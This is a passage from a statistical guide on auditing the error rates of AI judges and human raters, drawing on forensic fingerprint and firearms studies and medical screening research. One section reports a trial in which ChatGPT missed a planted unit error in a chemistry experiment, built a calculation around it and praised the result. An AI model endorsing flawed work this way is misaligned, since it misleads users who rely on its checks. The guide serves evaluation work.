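The safest plan is to check each group in proportion to its size. With n checks and an overall error rate p, the estimate from a simple random sample has variance p(1 − p)/n. Proportional checks remove the part due to differences between groups, which is the average of (pₕ − p)², weighted by group size, divided by n, where pₕ is the error rate in group h. This part can't be negative, so apart from rounding, the plan does at least as well as simple random sampling. Grouping the running example by verdict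 removes 11% of the variance. Grouping by a confidence score that separated right verdicts from wrong ones more sharply would remove more.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether more elaborate methods improve the estimate, and by how much. They took sets of AI answers that people had already judged in full, hid the judgements, and revealed only those each method selected. After they grouped the cases into ten bands by automatic score, using the scores again to adjust the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Sampling some bands more heavily than others sometimes helped more, but it could also make the estimate worse when cases with confident scores varied a lot. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands.

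Earlier tests on image classifiers support the same conclusion. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Neyman's allocation on some tasks brought substantial improvements that proportional allocation didn't match, but on others it sometimes did worse than the baseline.

### Checking only some kinds of case

All of these plans check some cases from every group. In practice, people often check whatever is disputed, flagged or easy to get. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a common approach in which researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, find that an AI judge agrees with the experts often enough, and then rely on the judge alone.

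Checking only disputed cases can give a misleading error rate. Suppose a second judge disagrees with the first on 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, and the first judge is wrong on 400 of those. Both judges are also wrong on 600 of the answers they agree on, so the first judge's true error rate is 10%. Experts who check only the disputed answers will find an error rate of 40%. If they assume that every verdict the judges agree on is right, they will get 4%. Checking 100 random verdicts from the agreed group would find about seven of the shared mistakes.

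Sometimes one verdict rules out any later check. In the factory that Steiner and colleagues describe, every component that passes inspection eventually gets an accurate test, but under the simplest procedure a component that fails is scrapped or reworked without that test. The factory therefore knows how many components passed and were good, how many passed and were bad, and how many failed. Because these counts add up to the total, only two of them are independent. However many components the factory makes, two numbers can't determine three unknowns: the false-pass rate, the false-fail rate and the share of components that are good.

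Steiner and colleagues solve this by measuring a random sample of the failed components again with the same gauge. Using realistic but constructed data for a day's output of 2,450 components, they estimated that 56% of those that failed the first inspection were good, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. They assume that the gauge's errors are independent from one inspection to the next. AI judges and people often repeat their mistakes, so an auditor checking them needs reference answers for some of the failed cases.

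Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It is common in screening because doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical study of 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all |
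|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%, and raised a false alarm for 25 of the 60 people without cancer, or 42%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed correcting for this by applying the share of cancers found in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result. With this correction, the scan misses 50 of 117 cancers, or 43% rather than 9%, and raises false alarms for 9% of patients without cancer rather than 42%.

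This is the same arithmetic as the estimate of the judge's false-pass rate, but Begg and Greenes have to assume that, among patients with the same scan result, having a biopsy is unrelated to having cancer. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". If, among patients with normal scans, doctors mostly biopsied those with symptoms, the other 360 would have cancer less often than the 40 who were tested. If 2% of the 360 had cancer instead of 12.5%, the scan would have missed only about 15% of cancers. An auditor who picks cases at random within each verdict doesn't need to make the assumption, because the random draw makes it true.

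The correction raised the estimated share of cancers missed from 3% to 14% in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer. When several tests together decide who gets verified, researchers can estimate the missing results from verified patients with the same combination of test results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies this method to three screening tests for prostate cancer. An auditor could do the same if experts review a case whenever any of several AI judges fails it.

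### Unequal chances and heavy weights

An auditor can also give every case its own chance of being checked, as long as each chance is known and greater than zero. Each checked case is then weighted by one divided by its chance, so a wrong verdict that had a 1 in 50 chance of being checked counts as 50 wrong verdicts. The weighted total of wrong verdicts is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and the stratified estimate is a special case of it.

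Varying the chance of checking each verdict lets experts spend more time on doubtful ones. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, give the ideal rule for most estimates. Under this rule, when verdicts are either right or wrong, the chance of checking a verdict should be proportional to the square root of the probability that it is wrong. A verdict with a 16% chance of being wrong should be twice as likely to be checked as one with a 4% chance.

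Nobody knows these probabilities, so Gligorić and colleagues asked the AI model for its confidence and used the human labels collected so far to learn how that confidence related to its errors. They tried this on annotating text for politeness, stance on global warming and political bias, and needed over 25% fewer human labels for each. Relying on the AI model's labels alone was much worse. In one politeness task, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 52% of the time.

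This is safe because each case's chance of being checked is known. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that adapts its checks as results arrive, and reversed all the AI judges' responses on about 8% of cases. The method's guarantee still held because it depends on the random checks, not on the judges' accuracy.

Unequal chances are risky when the auditor trusts the confidence scores too much. Suppose a judge is unsure about 1,000 verdicts, of which 30% are wrong, and confident about 9,000, of which 2% are wrong. The true error rate is 4.8%. With 200 checks, the square-root rule would assign about 60 to the unsure verdicts and 140 to the confident ones. An auditor who thinks the confident verdicts are almost never wrong might check 190 unsure verdicts and only 10 confident ones.

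Each of those ten stands for 900 verdicts. About 82% of the time all ten will be right, and the auditor will typically report an error rate of about 3.0% ± 0.7 points. That range is misleadingly narrow because the standard formula treats a group with no observed errors as if it had no uncertainty. If one of the ten is wrong, the estimate jumps to about 12%. The method is right on average, but the estimate from any single audit will probably be well below the true error rate or far above it.

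Cronin and Vickers show the same thing in their screening example. Only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each missed cancer the biopsies found stands for ten. If they had found one instead of two, the estimated share of cancers missed would have dropped from 23% to 13%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study that estimated, after correction, that a cervical cancer test missed no cases. The study had found no missed cases among the women it verified, and a single one would have raised the estimated share missed to 30%. In their simulations of a screening study with 10% of participants verified, 95% intervals for a common summary of test accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

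Checking a small pilot sample first can show where the errors are. On one set of 19 AI systems, Liu and colleagues found that a cautious version of this approach gave better estimates for 17 of them than allocating checks by score alone. But ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the pilot and later checks combined contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. In eight tests on human preferences between answers, the same approach beat allocation by score only once.

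Unequal allocation may not save much. Kim calculated the savings for a design with two groups of cases that combines human reviews with an AI judge's ratings. When the judge predicted human ratings very well in one group and poorly in the other, varying the rate of human review between the groups saved up to 12.9% of the reviews. With a moderate difference, the saving was barely 2%. An auditor with a few hundred checks usually does better to stay close to proportional allocation and make sure that no large group gets only a handful.

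### Clusters and small batches

The formulas so far treat the checked verdicts as independent. This fails when cases come in clusters, such as ten questions about the same document. If the judge misunderstands the document, it may get most of the ten wrong. In the English benchmark that Tang and Qu used, about five pairs come from each grammatical pattern, so one badly designed pattern could produce several doubtful labels.

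Suppose experts check ten answers about each of 20 documents, and errors on the same document have a correlation of 0.3. If a single check has variance v, the total for ten independent checks would have variance 10v. The correlation adds 0.3v for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different answers, which brings the variance to 37v. The 200 checks therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 200/3.7, or 54, independent checks would. Checking one answer about each of 200 documents would avoid this loss of precision. If that isn't practical, the auditor should calculate an error rate for each document and base the standard error on how much these 20 rates differ.

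The same number of checks gives a more precise estimate of the error rate in a smaller batch. Checked verdicts add no sampling uncertainty, so when an expert checks n of the N verdicts in a batch, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − n/N. This factor lowers the variance by only 2% when 200 of 10,000 verdicts are checked, but halves it when 200 of 400 are checked.

If all 200 of those checks are clean, any errors must be among the other 200 verdicts. If the batch had five errors, the chance that the sample missed all five would be about 3%, and with four errors the chance would be about 6%. The 95% upper bound is therefore four errors in 400, or 1%, compared with 1.5% for 200 clean checks from a very large population. This tighter bound applies only to those 400 verdicts. The correction doesn't apply if the auditor wants to know how the rater will do on similar cases next month,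 because the batch is then only a sample.

### What official guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, but doesn't specify how many of a grader's verdicts to check.

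Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, made AI agents look overconfident. An agent that was sure of a correct solution lost credit when the answer key was wrong. Removing tasks with known grading errors improved almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own success.

The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and is more explicit about graders. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its guidance advises outside evaluators to validate AI judges against human judgements "on a representative sample", and asks for the same check on AI scanners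 that search transcripts for signs of cheating. It also suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. It recommends a statistical calculation to choose the number of test questions, but doesn't specify how many verdicts humans should check.

Requiring a representative sample is sound but isn't enough when bad cases are rare. An evaluator could follow the advice with 300 checks on a benchmark where 1% of answers are bad, see only about three bad answers, and still know almost nothing about the judge's false-pass rate. Guidance that named the error rate to bound and how tight the bound must be would be more useful than a fixed number of checks, because the number needed depends on both.

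*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, on items chosen at random and kept separate from any used to tune the judge. This advice is for comparing AI systems with tests that correct for the judge's bias. Thirty labels are too few to estimate most judges' false-pass rates. In the running example, 30 random answers would include only about five bad ones. Estimating the judge's false-pass rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 380 random checks, or 300 if the auditor split them optimally between the judge's passes and fails.

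## Establishing the right answers

After drawing a sample, the auditor must determine the right verdict on each case. Reference answers come from five main sources, and all of them can be wrong.

| Source | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | One careful reading per case | Slips, and any misconception the expert holds |
| Several experts, with adjudication | Two or more readings per case | Misconceptions that most of them share |
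| A later outcome | Months or years of waiting | Some outcomes never appear, and others have a different cause |
| A mechanical check, such as running a program | Building the check, after which each case costs little | It misses whatever its author didn't think of |
| Planted cases | Constructing realistic cases | They may not resemble natural cases, and the rater may recognise them |

Past verdicts are a convenient substitute for known answers, but they may be wrong. PCAST (2016), a review of forensic methods for the US president, describes a British test in which 130 fingerprint examiners each judged ten pairs of prints. Nine pairs came from past police cases, and the researchers presumed that they matched. If the police had got one of those pairs wrong, an examiner who correctly judged that it didn't match would have been marked wrong.

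Adding experts reduces errors from slips. If each expert is independently wrong on 10% of cases, the majority of three is wrong on only 2.8%. The auditor can get the same accuracy with fewer readings by asking two experts and calling in a third only when they disagree. That happens on 18% of cases, so the average is 2.18 readings per case instead of three. But if half of each expert's errors come from misconceptions that all the experts share, the majority of three is wrong on 5.8% of cases, and no number of extra experts would bring this below 5%.

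Majorities can also be wrong when a lone dissenter is right. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) cites a study of 226 palm print examiners. In 45 instances, an examiner declared a match although the consensus was that the prints came from different people, and in 36 of these the consensus was wrong. An auditor who used the consensus as the reference would have counted those 36 correct verdicts as mistakes, though the 45 instances don't show how often majorities err overall.

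Later outcomes and mechanical checks do not rely on opinion, but they can leave the right answer uncertain. If a patient develops cancer two years after a clear scan, the radiologist may have missed a tumour, or the tumour may have started growing after the scan. A program that tests code can establish that the code fails a test, but code that passes every test may still contain a bug.

### The sum-and-difference bound

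Suppose a rater disagrees with the reference answers on 4% of cases, and the references are wrong on 3%. The rater's true error rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 7%.

To see why, let a be the share of cases where only the rater is wrong, b the share where both are wrong, and c the share where only the reference is wrong. With pass/fail verdicts, a rater and a reference that are both wrong give the same answer, so the case looks like an agreement. This gives three equations:

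- observed disagreement rate: d = a + c
- reference error rate: e = b + c
- rater's true error rate: t = a + b

Adding the first two and subtracting 2c gives t = d + e − 2c. The auditor doesn't know c, but it can't be less than zero or more than the smaller of d and e. The true error rate therefore lies between the difference and the sum of the two known rates:

|d − e| ≤ t ≤ d + e

The example has 400 disagreements and 300 faulty references in 10,000 cases. The rater's error rate depends on how many of the faulty references are among the disagreements.

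| Faulty references among the disagreements | Rater wrong, reference right | Both wrong | Rater's true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 150 | 250 | 150 | 4% |
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 7% |

An auditor can get a single figure for the rater's error rate, t, by assuming that the rater errs independently of the references, whose error rate is e. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is d = t(1 − e) + e(1 − t). Rearranging gives t = (d − e)/(1 − 2e). With d = 4% and e = 3%, t is 0.01/0.94, or about 1.1%.

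This is close to the lowest possible value. If the errors are independent, a rater that is wrong on 1.1% of cases would share only about three of the 300 faulty references, so almost all the faulty references would fall among the disagreements. Independence is therefore nearly the most favorable assumption for the rater here, although it sounds neutral.

Sampling error widens the range further. If the 4% came from 8 disagreements in 200 random checks, an exact 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 1.7% to 7.7%. With references wrong on 3% of cases, the rater's true error rate could then be anywhere from zero to 10.7%. The 3% must also be estimated. If a panel re-examines 50 random references and finds no mistakes, the references could still be wrong on up to 5.8% of cases.

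Errors in the reference labels distort the measured false-pass rate most when bad cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, and the experts recognise all of them but also wrongly label 1% of the good answers as bad. Of the 199 answers they call bad, 99 are good. A perfect judge would pass those 99, so its false-pass rate would appear to be about 50%. Before reporting a false-pass rate, the auditor should have the experts recheck the passed answers they called bad, though this can't find errors that the judge and the experts share.

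### Blind checking

An error that the rater and the reference share never shows up as a disagreement. Some of these errors come from shared training or from a case that misleads everyone. Auditors create others by showing the rater's verdict to the expert who sets the reference answer.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of answers, and an expert working blind would notice every mistake. If the expert sees the judge's verdicts first and accepts half of the mistakes, the audit will find 5% disagreement. The references will also be wrong on 5% of cases, and the judge will share all of those errors. The judge's true error rate is therefore at the top of the range, 5% + 5% = 10%.

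There is good evidence that what examiners are told about a case can influence their conclusions. Scurich and Albright report that in the only empirical study of second opinions on firearms comparisons, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The study couldn't show which examiners were right because it used real cases with unknown answers. In a small experiment that PCAST describes, five fingerprint examiners looked again at pairs they had matched in real cases five years earlier. The researchers led them to believe that the prints were from a notorious mistaken match, and four of the five no longer declared a match.

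That mistake followed the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when an FBI examiner matched a print from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, an American who had nothing to do with the attack. Investigators found that features of Mayfield's print had led examiners to start seeing matching features in the crime scene print that weren't there. The FBI now requires examiners to document what they see in a crime scene print before looking at a suspect's.

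Blind checking also requires a mix of cases that the judge passed and cases that it failed. If an auditor sends experts only the passed cases, the experts can work out what the judge decided.

### More cases or more experts per case

An auditor with a budget of 600 expert readings could check 600 cases once or 200 cases three times. Suppose the judge and each expert are independently wrong on 10% of cases, and the auditor knows the experts' error rate exactly. If the auditor corrects for that rate with the formula above, 600 single readings give the judge's error rate with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Using the majority of three readings on each of 200 cases gives a standard error of 2.5 points, so checking more cases is better.

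But auditors seldom know the experts' error rate that well. If it could be anywhere from 7% to 13%, the corrected estimate from single readings could range from 6.8% to 12.8%, even before allowing for sampling error. Using the majority answer of three experts narrows that range to 8.4% to 11.2%. Extra experts are worth paying for when uncertainty about the reference answers is larger than the sampling error.

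Having two experts read a random subset of the cases is often enough. Experts who err independently on 10% of cases will disagree on 18%, so their disagreement rate indicates how often they err, but it does not capture mistakes they share.

### Estimating error rates without references

The camshaft example used a latent class model to estimate a gauge's error rates from its readings alone. Statisticians can apply the same kind of model to several raters who judge the same cases. The latent, or hidden, class is whether each case is good or bad.

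Danila, Steiner and MacKay, in *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates*, give the model for a factory gauge that tests each part r times. Let g be the share of parts that are good, α the false-pass rate and β the false-fail rate. The probability of a particular sequence of results with s passes is

g(1 − β)^s β^(r−s) + (1 − g)α^s (1 − α)^(r−s)

The two terms are the probabilities of getting that sequence from a good part and from a bad part. The statistician looks for the values of g, α and β that make the observed results most likely.

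At least three readings per part are necessary. A part can pass from zero to r times, and the shares of parts in these r + 1 groups add up to one, so the data provide r independent numbers to determine three unknowns. Three different raters are also just enough. Their six error rates and g make seven unknowns, and their eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven independent numbers. The statistician must also assume that raters pass good cases more often than bad ones, because otherwise swapping the two classes would fit the data equally well.

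The model multiplies probabilities within each class, which assumes that raters err independently on cases in that class. If they don't, the estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose three AI judges mark 1,000 answers, of which 200 are bad. Forty of the bad answers contain a misconception that all three judges share, so the judges treat them like good answers. Each judge independently fails 5% of the answers that look good to it and passes 10% of the other 160 bad ones.

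The model will estimate that there are 840 "good" answers and 160 "bad" ones, with a false-pass rate of 10%. Apart from chance variation, it will fit the verdicts perfectly. But each judge passes 38 of the 40 misleading answers and 16 of the other 160 bad ones, so its actual false-pass rate is 27%. Adding more answers, or more judges with the same misconception, wouldn't correct this error.

Reference answers would quickly expose the problem. About 720 of the answers pass all three judges, and under the model, practically none of these are bad. But if experts checked 100 of them at random, they would find about five bad ones.

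Danila and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the error rate vary from part to part, which requires at least five readings of each. They still have to assume that very few parts have an error rate above 50%. In their simulations, the false-pass rate was hard to estimate when bad parts were rare, even with 2,000 parts and ten readings of each, so they recommend sampling parts that have already failed once, because many more of those are bad. A latent class model can therefore help an auditor learn more from a small set of reference answers, but an auditor with no reference answers has to rely on an assumption that can't be tested using the verdicts.

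### Planted fingerprints

Forensic scientists have tested human raters on a large scale with cases whose answers they knew because they had built the cases themselves. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a study by the FBI and Noblis, a research company, in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had a latent print, the often faint or smudged kind that people leave on objects, and a clearer print from a known finger. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the 224 non-matching pairs, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for close lookalikes.

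The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or 0.15%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85% wrongly ruled out at least one true match.

No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working blind would probably have caught all six. Examiners more often shared mistakes in ruling out matches, because some pairs misled many of them. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly rule out a true match 0.85% of the time, more often than if their errors were independent. The US Justice Department had suggested multiplying one examiner's error rate by another's to estimate the error rate after verification, but PCAST rejected this because difficult prints can mislead both examiners.

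In a successor study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) gave each of 156 examiners 80 non-matching pairs and 20 matching ones. The non-matching prints came from a newer FBI system, which can find even closer lookalikes. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs and 2,830 to matching ones. False matches made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and wrong exclusions made up 4.2% of responses to matching pairs. Both percentages are shares of all responses, including those where the examiner found a print unusable or reached no conclusion. Among definite conclusions alone, they would be about 0.3% and 6.3%.

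One participant made most of the false matches in the successor study, and excluding that person would cut the false-match rate by more than half. A bound calculated as if the 11,394 checks were independent would not account for how heavily the result depends on which 156 people took part.

In 2016, PCAST calculated 95% upper bounds on error rates from the two fingerprint studies it considered properly designed. It left out comparisons where the examiner reached no conclusion, reasoning that courts usually hear about definite conclusions.

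| Study | False matches | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI–Noblis | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST recommended giving jurors the upper bounds from both studies, 1 in 306 from FBI–Noblis and 1 in 18 from Miami-Dade. Some commentators then quoted 1 in 18 as the error rate for fingerprints. *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016) objects that an upper bound is not an estimate, that the FBI–Noblis study was better designed, and that 35 of the 42 Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical. It also acknowledges that applying experimental results to real cases adds more uncertainty than the sampling error in PCAST's bounds.

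The objection to quoting 1 in 18 as an estimate is clearly right. Excluding the 35 possible clerical errors is harder to justify. PCAST considers it inappropriate to remove errors after seeing the results, and the Miami-Dade researchers couldn't be certain that these were clerical. An examiner who records the wrong answer in a real case can also do serious harm. Whether to count the 35 errors depends on whether casework has safeguards against such slips that the test lacked.

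### When experts legitimately disagree

Knowing which finger left a print doesn't settle whether the print contains enough detail to justify a conclusion. Ulery and colleagues had an average of 23 examiners judge each pair of prints. When the prints were good enough to attempt an identification, the examiners were unanimous on only 48% of the matching pairs and 33% of the non-matching ones. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between examiners to their different thresholds for reaching a decision. An examiner who says "inconclusive" when a colleague declares a match may be more cautious without being mistaken.

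Disagreement of this kind is also common when people judge AI output. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, studied 15 trained raters who scored summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 7. When two raters scored the same summary for factual accuracy, they gave the same score 68.5% of the time and scores more than one point apart 22.6% of the time. Some raters were consistently harsher than others.

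They adjusted for this with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. In its simplest form, for pass/fail verdicts, the model is

log(P/(1 − P)) = q − h

where P is the probability that a rater passes an answer, q is the answer's quality and h is the rater's harshness. An answer with q = 1 would have a 73% chance of passing with an average rater (h = 0) but only 50% with a harsher one (h = 1). The model can separate q from h only if the raters' cases overlap, and the researchers suggest three to five raters per item. Their adjustment changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. But harshness here is relative to the other raters, so the model can't show whether the whole group is too lenient.

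An auditor shouldn't force an answer onto cases where competent experts remain divided. Suppose experts agree on 160 of 200 checked cases and are split on the other 40, and the judge differs from them on 8 of the 160. The judge's error rate is 5% on the clear cases, but across all 200 it could be anything from 4% to 24%, depending on how the auditor treats the split ones. Reporting only the 5% would make the judge look better tested than it is, because the cases that divide experts are often the ones that matter most. A more informative report would add how often the judge agrees with a typical expert on the split cases, and how often the experts agree with each other.

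### Counting inconclusive verdicts

The treatment of uncertain cases has caused a long dispute over firearms examiners. Monson and colleagues, who work for the FBI, sent bullets and cartridge cases to 173 volunteers. For bullets from different guns, the examiners declared 20 false matches, correctly ruled out 961 matches and called 1,861 comparisons inconclusive. For bullets from the same gun, they declared 1,076 correct matches, wrongly ruled out 41 and called 288 inconclusive. The error rates depend enormously on what an auditor does with the inconclusive verdicts:

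| Treatment of inconclusive verdicts | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out altogether | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Counted as errors | 66% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues defend the first treatment. A gun may leave too few marks on a bullet to support any conclusion, and an examiner who says so has made no false claim about the bullet's source. They argue that counting such verdicts with the false matches would mix a serious mistake with an honest statement of uncertainty.

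Critics reply that the low error rates depend on how readily examiners decline to answer. An examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would have an error rate of zero. *A call for open science in forensics* argues that each examiner's threshold for an inconclusive verdict directly affects the measured accuracy. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites Scurich's argument that an inconclusive answer is not "a pass", and adds that calling a comparison inconclusive instead of ruling out a match could artificially lower the rate of wrong exclusions.

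A study of handwriting examiners led to a similar argument. The examiners wrongly attributed 114 of 3,713 samples (3.1%) to the same writer. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that including inconclusive verdicts in the total effectively counted them as correct, and that leaving them out would raise the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they hadn't counted these verdicts as correct when calculating how often examiners were right, and that they had reported Kukucka's preferred rate among several others.

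If a gun did not fire the bullet, 0.7% is the chance that an examiner in this study would say it did. For someone who hears only definite conclusions, the 2.0% is more relevant. The 66% is how often examiners failed to clear a gun that hadn't fired the bullet, which is not a rate of false accusations. Anyone auditing examiners, or an AI judge that can answer "unsure", should publish all the counts so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

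An inconclusive verdict can be evidence that two bullets came from different guns. In the FBI study, examiners gave inconclusive verdicts on 65% of comparisons between bullets from different guns, but on only 20% of those between bullets from the same gun. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found the same for cartridge cases in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, and they urge prosecutors to disclose inconclusive verdicts to the defence.

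Treating the consensus as the right answer doesn't resolve the dispute. Scurich and Albright report that in the unusually hard 2023 bullet test, the testing company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Examiners declared a false match in 19.2% of the difficult comparisons, and among definite answers, 37% were false matches. Scurich and Albright recommend replacing the inconclusive option with confidence ratings, which would show how well each examiner distinguishes matches from non-matches at any confidence threshold.

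The firearms study also shows why an auditor of many raters shouldn't pool their verdicts as if a single rater had made them all. About 80% of the examiners made no errors on bullets. Across bullets and cartridge cases, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports that 13 of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors. Assuming one shared error rate would give an interval of about 0.4% to 1.1% for the false-match rate on bullets. Monson and colleagues let the rate vary between examiners and got a wider interval of 0.3% to 1.4%.

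### Planted errors and raters who know they are tested

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes a similar protocol for testing AI judgement in science. The tester starts with a verified case, makes copies that each contain one planted error, and shows each version to the AI model in a fresh conversation. The verified case is included to reveal false alarms. The tester first makes a neutral request to evaluate the results, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally asks for a line-by-line check.

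In a trial on a student chemistry experiment, ChatGPT caught three of five planted errors when first asked, and all five after being told that the teaching assistant supposedly had doubts. It initially missed a volume given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres, built a plausible calculation around it and praised the result. It later noticed the wrong unit but kept the wrong yield. Lavinda therefore scores finding an error separately from correcting it.

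The trial is far too small to estimate an error rate. With two of five errors missed, the 95% upper bound on the share missed is 81%, and even with none missed it would be 45%. Each version had only one run, some copies differed from the original in more than the planted error, and Lavinda alone judged the answers, knowing which version each came from. The protocol is still useful because it shows that the measured rate can depend on how the tester asks. An auditor who wants to know how a judge performs in ordinary use should give it the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anything is wrong.

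Human raters may also respond to signs that they are being tested. The participants in the fingerprint and firearms studies knew they were being studied, and might have taken more care or been more cautious than usual. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this. Staff outside the firearms section create mock cases, package them like police submissions and slip them into the normal workload. They mark the bullets with ink that is visible only under ultraviolet light, so that they can later tell which gun fired each one. For 12 comparisons, the right answer was lost because someone had forgotten the marks or they had rubbed off.

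Between 2015 and 2021, the Houston examiners compared 143 pairs of items from different guns without declaring a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-match rate would be 2.1%. The bound should be somewhat higher, because the comparisons came from only 51 cases and 11 examiners, with two examiners agreeing on each conclusion. The examiners called 74% of the comparisons inconclusive, and the bound for the 37 with a definite answer is 7.8%.

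The Houston examiners gave inconclusive verdicts at a high rate even though they didn't know which cases were tests. This is some evidence that such verdicts don't just come from examiners being more cautious when tested, but it is weak because the bullets and guns differed from those in the FBI study. Disguising test cases is expensive for a crime laboratory, which has to fire real guns and imitate police paperwork. It is much easier with an AI judge, because the auditor can mix planted answers among the ordinary ones in the same format. The planted answers still have to look natural, or the judge may treat them differently.

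## Computing the bound

Once an auditor has a random sample and reliable reference answers, the bound depends on the number of checks, n, and the number of errors among them, x. The basic formulas assume that the checks are independent, that the population is much larger than the sample, and that the auditor fixed n in advance. An auditor who keeps checking until the result looks good needs a different rule.

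### No errors found

A rater with error rate p gets one random case right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For mental arithmetic, the bound is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The value 3/n is always slightly higher than the result of the full formula, so it is a conservative estimate.

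| Checks, all without error | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10.0% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.00% |
| 2,995 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

To find how many clean checks a bound of p requires, an auditor can solve the formula for n, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. A bound of 5% takes 59 clean checks, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995, so making the bound ten times tighter requires about ten times as many checks. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number by only about half. The shortcut becomes 4.6/n, and a bound of 1% takes 459 clean checks instead of 299.

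All of those checks must be free of errors, which is hard even for a good rater. A rater that errs on 0.5% of cases, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 checks, so most audits find some errors.

### The exact interval

Suppose experts find 6 errors in 200 random checks, an observed rate of 3%. To find an upper limit on the true rate, the auditor calculates how often a rater with a given true rate would make six or fewer errors in 200 checks. This would happen 12% of the time at a true rate of 5%, so the data give little reason to reject 5%, but only 0.3% of the time at 8%. The upper limit is 6.4%, the true rate at which the chance falls to 2.5%.

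For the lower limit, the auditor asks how often a rater would make six errors or more. That chance is 2.5% at a true rate of 1.1%. The interval from 1.1% to 6.4% contains every rate that the data do not reject in either direction. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, with no approximation. In symbols, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

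Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.025, summing over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The lower limit solves the same equation with the sum running from x to n.

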